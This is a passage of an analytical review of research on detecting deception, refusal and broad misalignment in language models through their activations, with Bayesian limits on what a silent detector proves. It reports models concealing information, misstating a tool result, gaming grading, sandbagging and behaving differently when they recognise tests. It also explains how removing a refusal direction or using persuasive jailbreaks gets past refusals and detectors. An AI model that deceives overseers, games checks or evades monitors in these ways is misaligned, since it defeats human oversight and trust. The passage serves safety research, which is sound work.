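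The comparison across languages is the best controlled, but it is also where different mechanisms seem least likely. It shows that a probe can ignore the language of an instructed lie about a capital city. The comparison across formats matters more for premise 2, but the deceptive prompts in both formats contain a request for a falsehood, and the honest prompts do not. In Nyoma's bluffing game, the model invents its own lie, so the probe cannot be recognising a supplied wrong answer, but it could still be recognising a request to deceive.

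Different kinds of lying might still have something in common. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes a proposal by Joshi and colleagues that models learn clusters of truthful and untruthful characters from their training text. An untruthful character might emerge when a model is asked to role-play a liar or to bluff, and might also produce some lies that nobody asked for. A probe for that character would then detect a common cause. But it could fire on a harmless villain in a story, and could miss a model that misled users while otherwise behaving like an honest assistant.

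Nyoma also tried to use the direction to change behaviour in Qwen2.5. Adding it to honest replies never produced a plausible lie in eight attempts, and subtracting it from deceptive replies never restored the truth. The additions made the model replace the correct word with nonsense, such as "Harmony" instead of Mercury, which at first looked like success every time. These attempts provide no evidence that the direction helps cause the lies, though a clumsy intervention can fail even if the direction does help cause them.

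### Deception without an instruction

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) comes closest to separating deception from the instruction to deceive. In half of the study, Llama 3.1 70B received a fact and an instruction to answer honestly, fabricate an answer or omit the fact. In the other half, it received only a fact and a reason to hide it. In one prompt, the model is responsible for a factory's safety logs, and reporting an injury will bring heavy fines. A user then asks whether a guard failure caused an injury.

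The model sometimes answered honestly and sometimes didn't, so Luikham could compare honest and deceptive replies given under the same kind of incentive. A probe trained on these replies cannot succeed just by detecting an instruction to lie. Another language model labelled the replies, and in a sample of 120 its ratings matched a human's 85 per cent of the time for fabrication and 82 per cent for omission.

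A probe trained on this spontaneous deception had a balanced accuracy of 98.0 per cent on instructed deception. A probe trained on instructed deception scored 89.3 per cent on spontaneous deception, compared with 93.4 per cent for a probe trained and tested on spontaneous deception. Luikham also measured the cosine between the directions for the two settings, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. It was 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, compared with about 0.011 expected by chance, so the directions clearly overlap but are far from identical.

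This is the best evidence so far that the two settings share something besides the prompt, and the steering results support the same conclusion. Among the tempting scenarios in which the model had fabricated an answer, subtracting the fabrication direction found in the instructed setting made 97 per cent of the answers honest, compared with 86 per cent for the direction found in the spontaneous setting and 35 per cent for random directions. So a direction found in one setting can affect behaviour in the other, although the one Nyoma tried in a much smaller model did not.

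However, the shared component may not be deception. The deceptive answer is also the reassuring one in both the factory example and an instructed example where a user asks whether a delivery vehicle that needed human help finished its trip by itself. A probe that responded to good news would therefore do well on both. Luikham could check this with scenarios where the model has a reason to invent bad news.

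The steering results also suggest that there is more than one way to affect deception. The most effective directions came from the last token of the prompt, before the model began its reply. At the layer where Luikham compared them, the instructed and spontaneous directions from that position were almost perpendicular, with cosines of 0.052 for fabrication and 0.008 for omission. Luikham steered at earlier layers, where the directions might overlap more. If they don't, two nearly unrelated directions can both suppress deception, which is a reason to doubt that a single mechanism controls it.

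Transfer also depended heavily on choices that a developer would have to make in advance. The probe trained on instructed deception reached its 89.3 per cent at layer 35, when it was trained on the last token of the prompt and tested on the reply. Trained and tested the same way at layers 20 and 25, it did no better than chance. Luikham reports the combination that worked best on the spontaneous cases, so this figure benefits from the same kind of selection as the best-of-sixteen comparison.

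Even with that advantage, the probe missed about 18 per cent of the spontaneous deceptions, compared with about 9 per cent for a probe trained on spontaneous deception. For premise 2, the number of misses matters less than whether they are random or concentrated in one way of deceiving. Luikham trained classifiers on instructed examples to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty. In the spontaneous setting, these classifiers correctly labelled 99.5 per cent of the honest replies, but only 39 per cent of the omissions and 16 per cent of the fabrications.

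## Experiments on refusal and on broad misalignment

The deception experiments produced no direction that switches every kind of deception on and off. In 2024, researchers reported a direction that does this for refusal, where a model declines to do what a user asks. Refusal is also easier to study than deception because developers deliberately train models to do it, it usually shows in the first few words of the reply, and labelling it doesn't require working out what the model believes. Refusal is therefore a good candidate for a behaviour where premise 2 holds.

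### One direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the average activations on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. Removing the resulting direction made the models answer harmful requests they would otherwise have refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

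If r is the direction scaled to length 1, removing it from the activations x gives

x′ = x − (x · r) r.

The product x · r is the strength of the activations along the direction, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose a model has two activations, which average (5, 6) on harmful requests and (2, 2) on harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives r = (0.6, 0.8). A request with activations (5, 5) has a strength of 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. Subtracting 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6) leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose strength along r is 0. Adding (3, 4) to the harmless average gives the harmful average, (5, 6).

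Removing the refusal direction has few side effects on standard tests, but it lowers scores on TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the score of one small Gemma model fell from 55.8 to 47.8. The direction therefore seems to affect more than refusal.

Arditi and colleagues called the direction necessary and sufficient for refusal, though they presented their work as an existence proof. They called it necessary because removing it stopped refusals of the requests they tested, and sufficient because adding it caused refusals. Another direction might also pass both tests, and a model might refuse other kinds of request without using this direction.

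### Many directions that pass the same tests

Suppose the two-activation model refuses whenever its activations add up to 8 or more. The table shows the results of both tests for three directions, adding five units each time.

| Direction | Harmful request (5, 5) after removal | Harmless request (2, 2) after addition |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, −0.6), sum 0.2: answers | (5, 6), sum 11: refuses |
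| First activation only, (1, 0) | (0, 5), sum 5: answers | (7, 2), sum 9: refuses |
| Second activation only, (0, 1) | (5, 0), sum 5: answers | (2, 7), sum 9: refuses |

All three directions pass both tests, and so does every direction between the last two. But the model has only one rule for refusing, so finding many directions that control refusal does not show that there are many mechanisms.

The example also shows how a direction can pass both tests and still be a poor detector. If an unusual request produces activations (0, 9), the model refuses because they add up to 9. A researcher who had chosen the first activation as "the refusal direction" would see no sign of this refusal, and removing that direction would not prevent it.

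Wollschläger and colleagues found many such directions in real models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. They searched for directions by their effects rather than by averaging activations, adjusting each one until it passed both tests and removing it barely changed replies to harmless requests. They also found cones of refusal directions, the one-sided arrangement that Kumar could not test for in deception. Every model they tested had cones of up to five dimensions. However, as a cone's dimension increased, more of the directions sampled from it worked poorly, especially in smaller models.

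Perpendicular directions do not necessarily work independently, because removing one in an early layer can alter what later layers compute. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference of means, but removing either one weakened the other in later layers. They therefore defined a stricter condition. Two directions λ and μ are representationally independent if, at every layer,

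cos(x, λ) = cos(x after removing μ, λ) and cos(x, μ) = cos(x after removing λ, μ).

Under this condition, removing either of two directions does not change how closely the activations align with the other. The search found several refusal directions that nearly met it. Removing any one of them stopped refusals far more often than removing a random direction, although each new direction worked less well than the last. In a small Gemma model, removing four of them together worked better than removing the difference-of-means direction. Text in the prompt could also weaken one of the directions, so that direction is not just an artefact of editing activations.

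The results don't establish Wollschläger and colleagues' conclusion that refusal has several independent mechanisms. If each direction belonged to a mechanism that could produce a refusal on its own, removing one direction would leave the other mechanisms able to produce it. Removing one was often enough to stop a refusal, so the directions may contribute to a shared decision, like the two activations whose sum must reach 8. There may still be separate mechanisms for the requests that the model kept refusing. Wollschläger and colleagues add that optimising all the directions towards the same target replies may have hidden more distinct mechanisms, and that other parts of the model might also control refusal.

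### Judging harm and refusing

The models in these experiments refused most of the harmful requests, so the difference of means could reflect how a model represents harmfulness, how it represents refusal, or both. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separated the two using cases where a model had answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. In three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, activations at the last token of the user's request grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, while those at the last token before the reply grouped mainly by whether the model would refuse.

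Zhao and colleagues took a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. In Llama 2, the average cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.1. Adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests, though the harmfulness direction was much less effective in two of the three models.

To distinguish the roles of the harmfulness and refusal directions, the researchers asked the models whether a prompt could cause harm and had them answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless prompt, such as a question about how to kill the lights in a room, the right answer is "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", which is good evidence that this direction affects the model's judgement. Adding the refusal direction left the answer at "No", but this is weaker evidence that the refusal direction doesn't affect judgement.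 "No" is a natural way to begin a refusal, so the refusal direction may make that word more likely, which would hide any change in judgement.

A model can represent a request as harmful without refusing it, so a refusal detector may find nothing even when the harmfulness signal is present. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models (trained them further on a small set of examples) to accept harmful requests, the harmfulness signal barely changed. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal high.

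A detector based on the harmfulness signal also misses attacks, mostly of particular kinds that differ between models. Zhao and colleagues tested such a detector on successful jailbreaks. In Llama 2 it caught all the prompts that used an optimised string of characters or a ready-made template, but only 41.6 per cent of those that used persuasion. In Qwen2 it caught 75 per cent of the persuasive prompts but only 53.5 per cent of the templates. Some persuasive prompts apparently lead the model to represent a harmful request as harmless, which leaves no harmfulness signal to detect.

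### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to harm, such as when a request is incomplete, needs an ability the model lacks, or treats the model as a person. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared eleven kinds of refusal, including these, several kinds of safety refusal, and mistaken refusals of harmless requests. They computed a direction for each kind in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

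In Gemma, most pairs of directions had cosines between 0.4 and 0.6, and some were nearly perpendicular. Joad and colleagues conclude that different kinds of refusal have distinct directions. But the cosines are hard to interpret, because most of the directions were computed by subtracting the average of the same pool of harmless prompts, which makes them look more alike. For example, if two kinds of refusal had unrelated average activations of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the harmless average were (0, 0, 1), the two directions would be (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1), with a cosine of 0.5. Cosines of this size could therefore come from the shared baseline. The safety refusals did group together, though, as we would expect if they had more in common with each other than with the rest.

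Joad and colleagues found that steering the models along any of the eleven directions had broadly similar effects. At the strength they report for Gemma, the model refused 92 to 100 per cent of the requests it should refuse and 93 to 100 per cent of those it should answer. Refusal rates this high leave little room for the directions to differ, but they found a similar trade-off with weaker steering. The directions differed mainly in how they made the model refuse. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person made it stress that it is not human, whereas the direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

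The ablation results are less clear. Joad and colleagues report that removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, while the models still refused roughly 30 to 50 per cent of the incomplete, unsupported and similar requests. This would suggest that those refusals partly depend on something else. But on a combined set of prompts that the models had refused, removing the same direction made them answer only 1.8 to 14.1 per cent, depending on the model. This is hard to reconcile with the near-elimination of safety refusals, or with the strong effect that Arditi and colleagues reported for a similar direction. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all eleven kinds of refusal made the models answer 69.5 to 87.1 per cent of those prompts. The kinds of refusal therefore seem to share a large component, but these figures don't show how much each kind depends on it.

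Joad and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to look for features that fired more often when the model refused a request than when it answered one. Some were active across many kinds of refusal, while others, such as one for legal disclaimers, were specific to one or a few. They describe this as a shared core with specialised additions. They took the activations from the token just before the reply, where we would expect some overlap if refusals for different reasons begin with similar words. They left open whether the same core exists earlier, while the model is processing the request.

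### Refusing because of ignorance or harm

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of refusal in a more controlled way. A model gives a knowledge-based refusal because it cannot know the answer, and a safety-based refusal because answering would be wrong. For example, it might refuse to give someone's phone number because the person does not exist or because the number is private. Son and colleagues built 213 sets of four prompts. Each set has one request of each kind, and each request has its own answerable control. This avoids the shared baseline that makes the eleven directions hard to compare.

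Son and colleagues tested three standard models and a version of each with extra training in both kinds of refusal. At the layer where the two refusal directions were most alike, their cosine was between 0.70 and 0.79, so they overlapped substantially. The paper also reports that each direction had a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 onto the direction halfway between them. That projection follows from the cosine c by the formula √((1 + c)/2), so it adds no evidence of overlap. Even two perpendicular directions would have a projection of 0.71.

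Transfer between the two kinds was much better in one direction than in the other.

| Probe trained on | Tested on safety refusals | Tested on knowledge refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Safety refusals | 82–86 per cent correct | 81–86 per cent correct |
| Knowledge refusals | 58–63 per cent correct | 95–96 per cent correct |

A researcher who trained a probe on safety refusals would find that it detected knowledge refusals about equally well, and might conclude that one detector covers both. A probe trained on knowledge refusals would be more accurate, but on safety refusals it would do little better than guessing, which gives 50 per cent. One possible reason is that the knowledge probe partly learns to recognise unfamiliar names, which safety requests need not contain. A probe that transfers from one kind of case to another therefore may not transfer the other way, even when the two kinds overlap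 substantially.

Son and colleagues suggest that the model first commits to refusing and then specifies the grounds. The shared direction promotes general words of refusal such as "sorry" and "regret". In the last few layers, the two kinds of refusal separate more sharply, with safety refusals favouring words such as "illegal" and "privacy". Their account describes when the reasons begin to affect the wording, but the model must have detected something about each request earlier to refuse it. The asymmetry between the probes also appears from the early layers, so the two kinds of refusal already differ there.

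### A control point is not the only route

Smoke detectors, wall buttons and a switch at reception could all ring the same bell in a building. Cutting the wire to the bell would silence all of them, and sending a current through it would ring the bell when there is no fire. The bell is a control point for alarms with different causes. An engineer who inspected only the smoke detectors would learn nothing about the wall buttons, and tests of the bell would not reveal a separate siren in the basement.

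The refusal experiments are consistent with this picture. Many different reasons for refusing seem to lead to a largely shared step shortly before the reply, though some differences between kinds of refusal remain. Zhao and colleagues traced part of one route to that step by separating the judgement of harm from the refusal. Models may also have backup refusal features. Joad and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Prakash and colleagues that found features that stay inactive until researchers suppress earlier ones.

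Premise 2 would hold even if instances of a behaviour had different causes, provided that they all passed through a shared last step with a detectable sign. Adding a direction shows only that it can produce the behaviour, and removing it shows only that the tested instances depended on it. Other instances may not depend on it, so these experiments cannot establish that every instance passes through such a step.

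A shared last step is also more likely for refusal than for deception. Refusals tend to use a small stock of phrases, so the model has to produce similar words whatever its reason for refusing. Deceptive replies have no characteristic wording. "The tests passed" reads the same whether true or false, so its wording gives no reason to expect a step that is shared with other lies but absent from honest replies.

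### Emergent misalignment

Another line of research gives more support to a common cause. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises the original discovery, by Betley and colleagues in 2025, that fine-tuning a model on a narrow fault can make it misbehave broadly. They fine-tuned several models to write code with security holes, and the models then also gave toxic or otherwise harmful replies to general questions, a result known as emergent misalignment. This did not happen after fine-tuning on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. The change therefore depended on both the insecure code and the context in which the model learned to write it.

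*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) showed that the effect extends beyond code. The OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and it became broadly misaligned each time. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

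Rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers had a similar effect. A reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written example, so Wang and colleagues suggest that the training may draw on a representation the model already has. The written reasoning of some of these models also contained references to adopting a different character, such as a "bad boy persona".

To look for such a representation, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They selected 1,000 candidates from the features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice, then steered the model with each one and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The most effective seemed to represent a toxic persona. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. It was active in every emergently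 misaligned model they examined. Its average activity on a single prompt was enough to distinguish these models from the aligned ones they compared.

Here one feature is linked to many kinds of harmful behaviour, including some very different from the training data. It could serve as an early warning, because it sometimes revealed misalignment before the model's sampled replies did. This result comes much closer to meeting premise 2 than anything in the deception experiments.

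However, the way Wang and colleagues measured misalignment may make its cause look more unified than it is. They counted a reply as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. A stock villain would say such things, so it is not surprising that a feature for toxic characters controls them. They deliberately excluded less blatant replies, such as those expressing a desire for more power. Even by this measure, nine other features also had strong effects, so the toxic persona may not be the only way to produce misalignment.

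### How general the common cause is

Later work offers some evidence that narrow training tends to produce the same broad change. In 2025 Soligo and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned on different data converge on a similar direction for misalignment. According to *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), they reported the following year that changing the model's general persona is an easier solution than learning only the narrow behaviour. Training would then favour the broad change even when the narrow one is enough to fit the data.

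In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to steer training away from that solution by varying the learning schedule. They found no strong examples of models that learned the narrow task equally well while staying better aligned on other questions. They also found that the changes fine-tuning made to activations on training prompts overlapped moderately to highly with those on unrelated test questions.

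But Zhang and colleagues report that the misalignment affected some questions more than others. The model's activations on a question before fine-tuning helped predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. So the outcome depends on how the model already represents each question, as well as on any general change of character.

These experiments also may not represent ordinary training well. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* cites an argument by Minder and colleagues that training on narrow data is an unrealistic stand-in for full training, and that researchers should mix in harmless data. Wang and colleagues found that the proportion of incorrect data affected whether broad misalignment appeared. Fine-tuning on human-written data caused it only if the model was already slightly misaligned or became slightly incoherent. A strong feature shared by models trained entirely on bad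 advice may therefore be less typical of models trained on a mixture.

### What an inactive persona feature would rule out

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model and finds that the toxic-persona feature is no more active than before. Since the feature was active in every emergently misaligned model that Wang and colleagues examined, this would be a good reason to doubt that the fine-tuning had caused the same kind of misalignment. It would be much weaker evidence against other kinds. The researchers found the feature by looking for what had changed in models trained on bad advice, and detecting misalignment in many similar models does not show that it would do so in different ones.

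In one of their own experiments, they trained a model on real coding tasks and it learned to exploit flaws in the grading. It did not become broadly misaligned, but it did become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, which are among the behaviours that the developers in Anthropic's sketch most need to rule out. If the toxic-persona feature tracks broad misalignment, it may remain inactive in such a model, because a model can delete failing tests to win its supervisor's approval without adopting the character of a villain.

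Broad misalignment can also persist when a model becomes more honest. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports an experiment on Llama 3.3 70B. Fine-tuning the model on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned replies from zero to 40.7 per cent and lowered its score on the MASK honesty test from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent. The researchers then used two methods to steer it with an honesty direction taken from the original model. Its honesty score rose to 79.4 and 74.6 per cent, but 24.2 and 20.8 per cent of its replies were still misaligned. More than half of the misalignment therefore remained, even though the model scored higher on honesty than it had before the harmful training.

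## How much a silent detector should lower suspicion

Existing detectors for deception, refusal and broad misalignment catch some cases much better than others. A negative result from such an uneven detector can still lower suspicion, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, can be used to calculate by how much.

### One mechanism or three

If D means that the model deceives and S means that the detector stays silent, the rule is

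P(D | S) = P(S | D) P(D) / [P(S | D) P(D) + P(S | not D) P(not D)].

Suppose a developer puts the chance that a model is deceptive at 10 per cent before running a detector. The detector flags 95 per cent of deceptive models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest ones. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 100 would be deceptive and 900 honest. The detector would stay silent on 5 of the deceptive models and 855 of the honest ones, so a model it doesn't flag has a 5 in 860 chance of being deceptive, or about 0.6 per cent.

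This calculation relies on premise 2 because it assumes the detector is equally sensitive to all deception. Suppose instead that a deceptive model uses one of three mechanisms, and that the detector is good at detecting only the first.

| Mechanism | Deceptive models using it | Sensitivity | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 95% | 3 |
| Second | 30 | 40% | 18 |
| Third | 10 | 5% | 9.5 |

The detector is now silent on 30.5 deceptive models and the same 855 honest ones. If it is silent on a model, the chance that the model is deceptive is 30.5 in 885.5, or about 3.4 per cent, nearly six times the earlier figure.

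The developer might hope to make up the difference by running the detector again on new, independent prompts. The next table gives the chance of deception after several runs, all silent.

| Silent runs | One mechanism | Three mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| 2 | 0.03% | 2.4% |
| 5 | below 0.00001% | 1.4% |
| 10 | effectively zero | 1.1% |

With three mechanisms, the chance of deception never falls below about 1.1 per cent, however many runs are silent. The detector flags the third mechanism 5 per cent of the time, as often as it flags honest models. Each run therefore removes the same fraction of both groups, and their ratio stays at 10 to 900. In general, the floor is roughly the prior chance of deception multiplied by the share of deceptive models that the detector flags at the same rate as honest ones, and the detector cannot measure that share.

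Even these figures assume that the runs are independent. If the developer reuses similar prompts, the detector will probably miss the same cases again, so it will also keep missing models that use the second mechanism. An honest model also has a 40 per cent chance of triggering at least one false alarm in ten runs. If the developer explains such alarms away and counts those runs as silent, the table's figures no longer apply.

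A different detector would help more than further runs of the first one. Once the first detector has eliminated the first two mechanisms, one silent run of a detector that catches the third 80 per cent of the time, with the same false-alarm rate, lowers the chance from 1.1 to about 0.2 per cent. But the developer has to know that the third mechanism exists, or be lucky, to choose such a detector.

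In practice, developers don't know the numbers in the first table. If all their test cases happened to rely on the first mechanism, as in Kim's jade argument, they would report a 0.6 per cent chance of deception when the right figure was 3.4 per cent.

### When silence is evidence at all

Under the law of likelihood, which many philosophers of science accept, an observation favours one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first than under the second. A detector's silence is therefore evidence of honesty only if the detector is more likely to stay silent on an honest model than on a deceptive one. By this test, the saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence holds for the third mechanism but not for the first.

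If finding something would be evidence for a hypothesis, not finding it must be evidence against it, though it may be very weak evidence. Suppose palaeontologists have a 2 per cent chance of finding a fossil intermediate between two species if the species share an ancestor, and a 1 per cent chance if they don't. Finding one would double the odds of a common ancestor. Not finding one would lower the odds by only about 1 per cent, because the search would probably fail either way. Similarly, silence from a detector that rarely fires on anything should lower suspicion only slightly, even if an alarm would raise it a lot.

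Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects to the view that absence counts as evidence only when researchers would strongly expect to find something. Scientists who study the distant past regularly argue from absence, although they seldom expect to find much. Brewer thinks this is justified because it gives them a framework for investigating related hypotheses, such as whether the evidence would have survived. A silent detector could likewise prompt researchers to ask what would have kept it silent. That is a good reason to do more research, but it is little help to a developer who has to decide this week whether to release the model.

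A detector's silence is no evidence at all when the search could not have found what it was looking for. In an example from the physicist Arthur Eddington, a man studies sea life using a net with a two-inch mesh and concludes that no sea creature is less than two inches long. His catch would look the same however many small fish there were. Similarly, if a dictionary lacks a feature for some kind of deception, a detector that relies on it would stay silent whether or not the model was deceiving in that way.

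A detector's silence can even be evidence of deception. Kumar's probe trained on factual questions usually scored honest MASK replies as more deceptive than deceptive ones, so with a threshold in the middle of those scores, it would be silent more often on deceptive replies than on honest ones. If developers train a model against a detector, the model may learn to deceive without setting it off, which would make the detector's silence uninformative.

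The law of likelihood also applies to everything researchers observed, which usually includes more than the absence of a deception feature. A search may also find other features that bear on whether the model deceives. For example, finding no active deception feature can lower suspicion, but if features for recognising a test were active, the combined result can raise it. Researchers who observe both should report both.

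### The rule of three

Premise 4, that the detector stayed silent, holds only for the cases tested. Statisticians have a simple way of extending such a result to similar cases. If an event has a true rate of p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that the data leave reasonably possible:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and p ≈ 3/n when p is small.

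By the rule of three, if 1,500 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, researchers can be 95 per cent confident that the side effect occurs in fewer than 1 in 500 similar patients.

The rule gives an upper limit, not an estimate. If the detector stays silent on thirty prompts, the limit is 10 per cent, but this does not mean that the model deceives in a tenth of its conversations. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, notes that using the rule to assign frequencies to unobserved side effects can make them look more common than they are.

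Three thousand silent conversations put the rate of hits below 1 in 1,000, but at a million conversations a day this still allows up to a thousand hits daily. The developer would need about three million silent conversations to lower that limit to one hit a day.

The limit also applies to detector hits, not to acts of deception. If the detector misses half of all deceptive acts at random, the limit on deception doubles. If it misses every act that uses one mechanism, the rule sets no limit on those acts. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises researchers who read that no serious side effects occurred to ask how thorough the detection methods were, as well as how many patients took part and for how long.

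Monitoring every conversation in deployment would solve the problem of sample size but not of thoroughness. *Missing data as data* compares a survey in which 99 per cent of a city's residents report no burglaries with one in which 10 per cent do. The first is much better evidence that burglary is rare, if people report truthfully. Similarly, monitoring more conversations gives much better evidence that deception is rare only if the detector fires when the model deceives.

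The cases also have to be independent and of the right kind. If 3,000 conversations are 100 versions each of 30 scenarios, and the scenario determines whether the model deceives, the developer has only 30 independent cases and a limit of 10 per cent. Developers can apply the rule to one kind of conversation, just as researchers can apply it to a subgroup of patients. If the model had something to gain by deceiving in only 60 of 3,000 conversations, the limit for that kind of conversation is 5 per cent. The rule gives no limit for kinds of conversation that the sample does not include.

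Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a document describing the model and the tests run on it, reports a check for sandbagging. Anthropic drew a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from evaluations of dangerous abilities, had another Claude model grade them, and had a researcher review the suspicious ones. They found no explicit sandbagging. If the transcripts can be treated as independent, the rule of three puts the rate of sandbagging that this procedure would catch below 0.3 per cent. This bound does not cover sandbagging that the model never mentions, and Anthropic accepted that "sufficiently subtle unverbalized sandbagging could easily go undetected".

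### Searching for what training changed

The sandbagging check relied on the model's written output. Anthropic has also searched its models' activations for signs of deception before releasing them, and the cards for three models from 2025 and early 2026 describe how.

One method compares a model with an earlier version of itself. For Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer, then measured which features became more active between an early stage of post-training (the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant) and the finished model. They used several sets of prompts, including scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, and the comparison found no features for deception or secrecy. Anthropic reported no evidence of sophisticated strategic deception, but called the experiments "far from airtight" and said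 that "absence of evidence does not conclusively rule this hypothesis out".

The search might well have missed a deceptive model's features, so finding none is weak evidence that the model is not deceptive. The search ranks features by how much their activity changes between the two stages, so a deception feature that was equally active at both would not stand out. It also averages over tokens, which favours features that are weakly active everywhere over those that are strongly active for a moment. If a deception feature rises by 5 on 20 tokens out of 10,000 and a formatting feature rises by 0.1 on all of them, the average rise is 0.01 for deception and 0.1 for formatting, so the formatting feature ranks far higher. One set of scenarios also closely resembled scenarios used in training, where the model had presumably learned to behave well.

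For Opus 4.6, Anthropic compared several stages of post-training in the same way and observed no "particularly concerning" patterns. Researchers also listed concepts in advance, including deception, distress and awareness of being tested, and found features that matched each one. They monitored these features on a fraction of the post-training transcripts, and another Claude model picked out the notable cases. This resembles the first steps of the 2024 safety-case sketch, though Anthropic used the features to find transcripts worth investigating, not to certify that the model was safe.

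### Features that were active

These searches often found active features related to deception, and the researchers then had to work out why they were active. During an automated audit, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 searched the web for news about interpretability research. The auditor supplied fake reports that Anthropic had shut down its interpretability team amid a scandal. The model left these out and told the user that the field was making progress.

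Anthropic examined the transcript with a dictionary of about 3 million features. A feature for ignoring prompt injections (text planted in a model's input to take control of it) was active before the reply. Features for holding back one's true thoughts and for fake explanations were also active. The researchers concluded that the model had correctly identified the results as an injection and had learned in training not to mention injections, but that it also represented its silence as concealment. They found the same pattern in several other training transcripts.

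Another feature, for fraud or deception, often fired when users asked Opus 4.5 to play a human character, even in harmless exercises such as practising customer service calls. Anthropic suggested a benign explanation, that the model was checking whether the role-play was deceptive, but could not rule out that it regarded the role-play as deceptive. Raising the detector's threshold to remove these false alarms would make its silence weaker evidence of honesty, because it would also miss more real deception, unless all the real cases scored higher than the role-play.

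In one Opus 4.6 transcript, features for deception became active only after the model had made a false statement. A tool returned 492 as the answer to a maths problem whose correct answer was 491, and the model told the user that the tool had returned 491. Anthropic traced how the deception features had influenced this answer. It found that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question, and that this earlier result had outweighed the tool's output. The features became active afterwards, apparently because the model then detected the discrepancy, so they did not cause the false statement. A detector that read the activations only up to that statement would have stayed silent.

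The researchers could explain these cases because a detector had fired and given them a transcript to examine. When a detector stays silent, they have no flagged transcript to start from.

### Tests that the model recognises

The comparison of features in Sonnet 4.5 found that, on scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, features for fake or suspicious content, fictional content and machine-generated text were among those that grew most during training. The model also said more and more often that it was being tested. Anthropic took this to mean that recognising a test had become more prominent in the model's processing, though the ability may have been there from early on.

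A deceptive model that recognises a test may behave honestly until the test is over, which lowers the detector's effective sensitivity. Suppose such a model recognises four tests out of five. A detector with 95 per cent sensitivity can then catch deception only in the fifth, and in the other four it fires at its false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. Its effective sensitivity is therefore 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 5 = 23 per cent. By Bayes' rule, one silent run lowers the chance that the model is deceptive from 10 to only about 8.3 per cent, even if all deception runs through one mechanism and the detector has its full 95 per cent sensitivity whenever that mechanism is active.

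Anthropic suppressed the features Sonnet 4.5 uses to recognise tests and repeated its audits to see how much this recognition affected the model's behaviour. Some of the changes made the model behave worse. In one scenario, it normally refused to train another model on user data marked "do not use", but with the feature for fake content suppressed, it used the data and noted that this broke the rules. In most of the additional misbehaviour, the model went along with harmful instructions rather than pursuing aims of its own. Even in the worst case, it behaved no worse than two earlier Claude models. Anthropic suspected that recognising a test simply reminds the model of its ethical principles.

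Researchers repeated the experiment on Opus 4.6, using directions that separate prompts mentioning a test from ordinary ones. Suppressing these directions made the model somewhat more willing to cooperate with misuse, but misbehaviour stayed near zero in tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Anthropic also checked whether the model still recognised the blackmail test. A version of the model trained to describe activations in words did so for 50 random tokens from each reply, and the researchers counted the model as aware if any of the descriptions suggested it. By this measure, the model still recognised the test fairly often after the suppression, so its good behaviour does not show what it would do if it believed the situation was real.

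However, the measure may exaggerate how much awareness remained. If each token's description had an independent 2 per cent chance of wrongly suggesting a test, the chance of at least one such error in 50 tokens would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. Without knowing the error rate, it is hard to say how much awareness there was.

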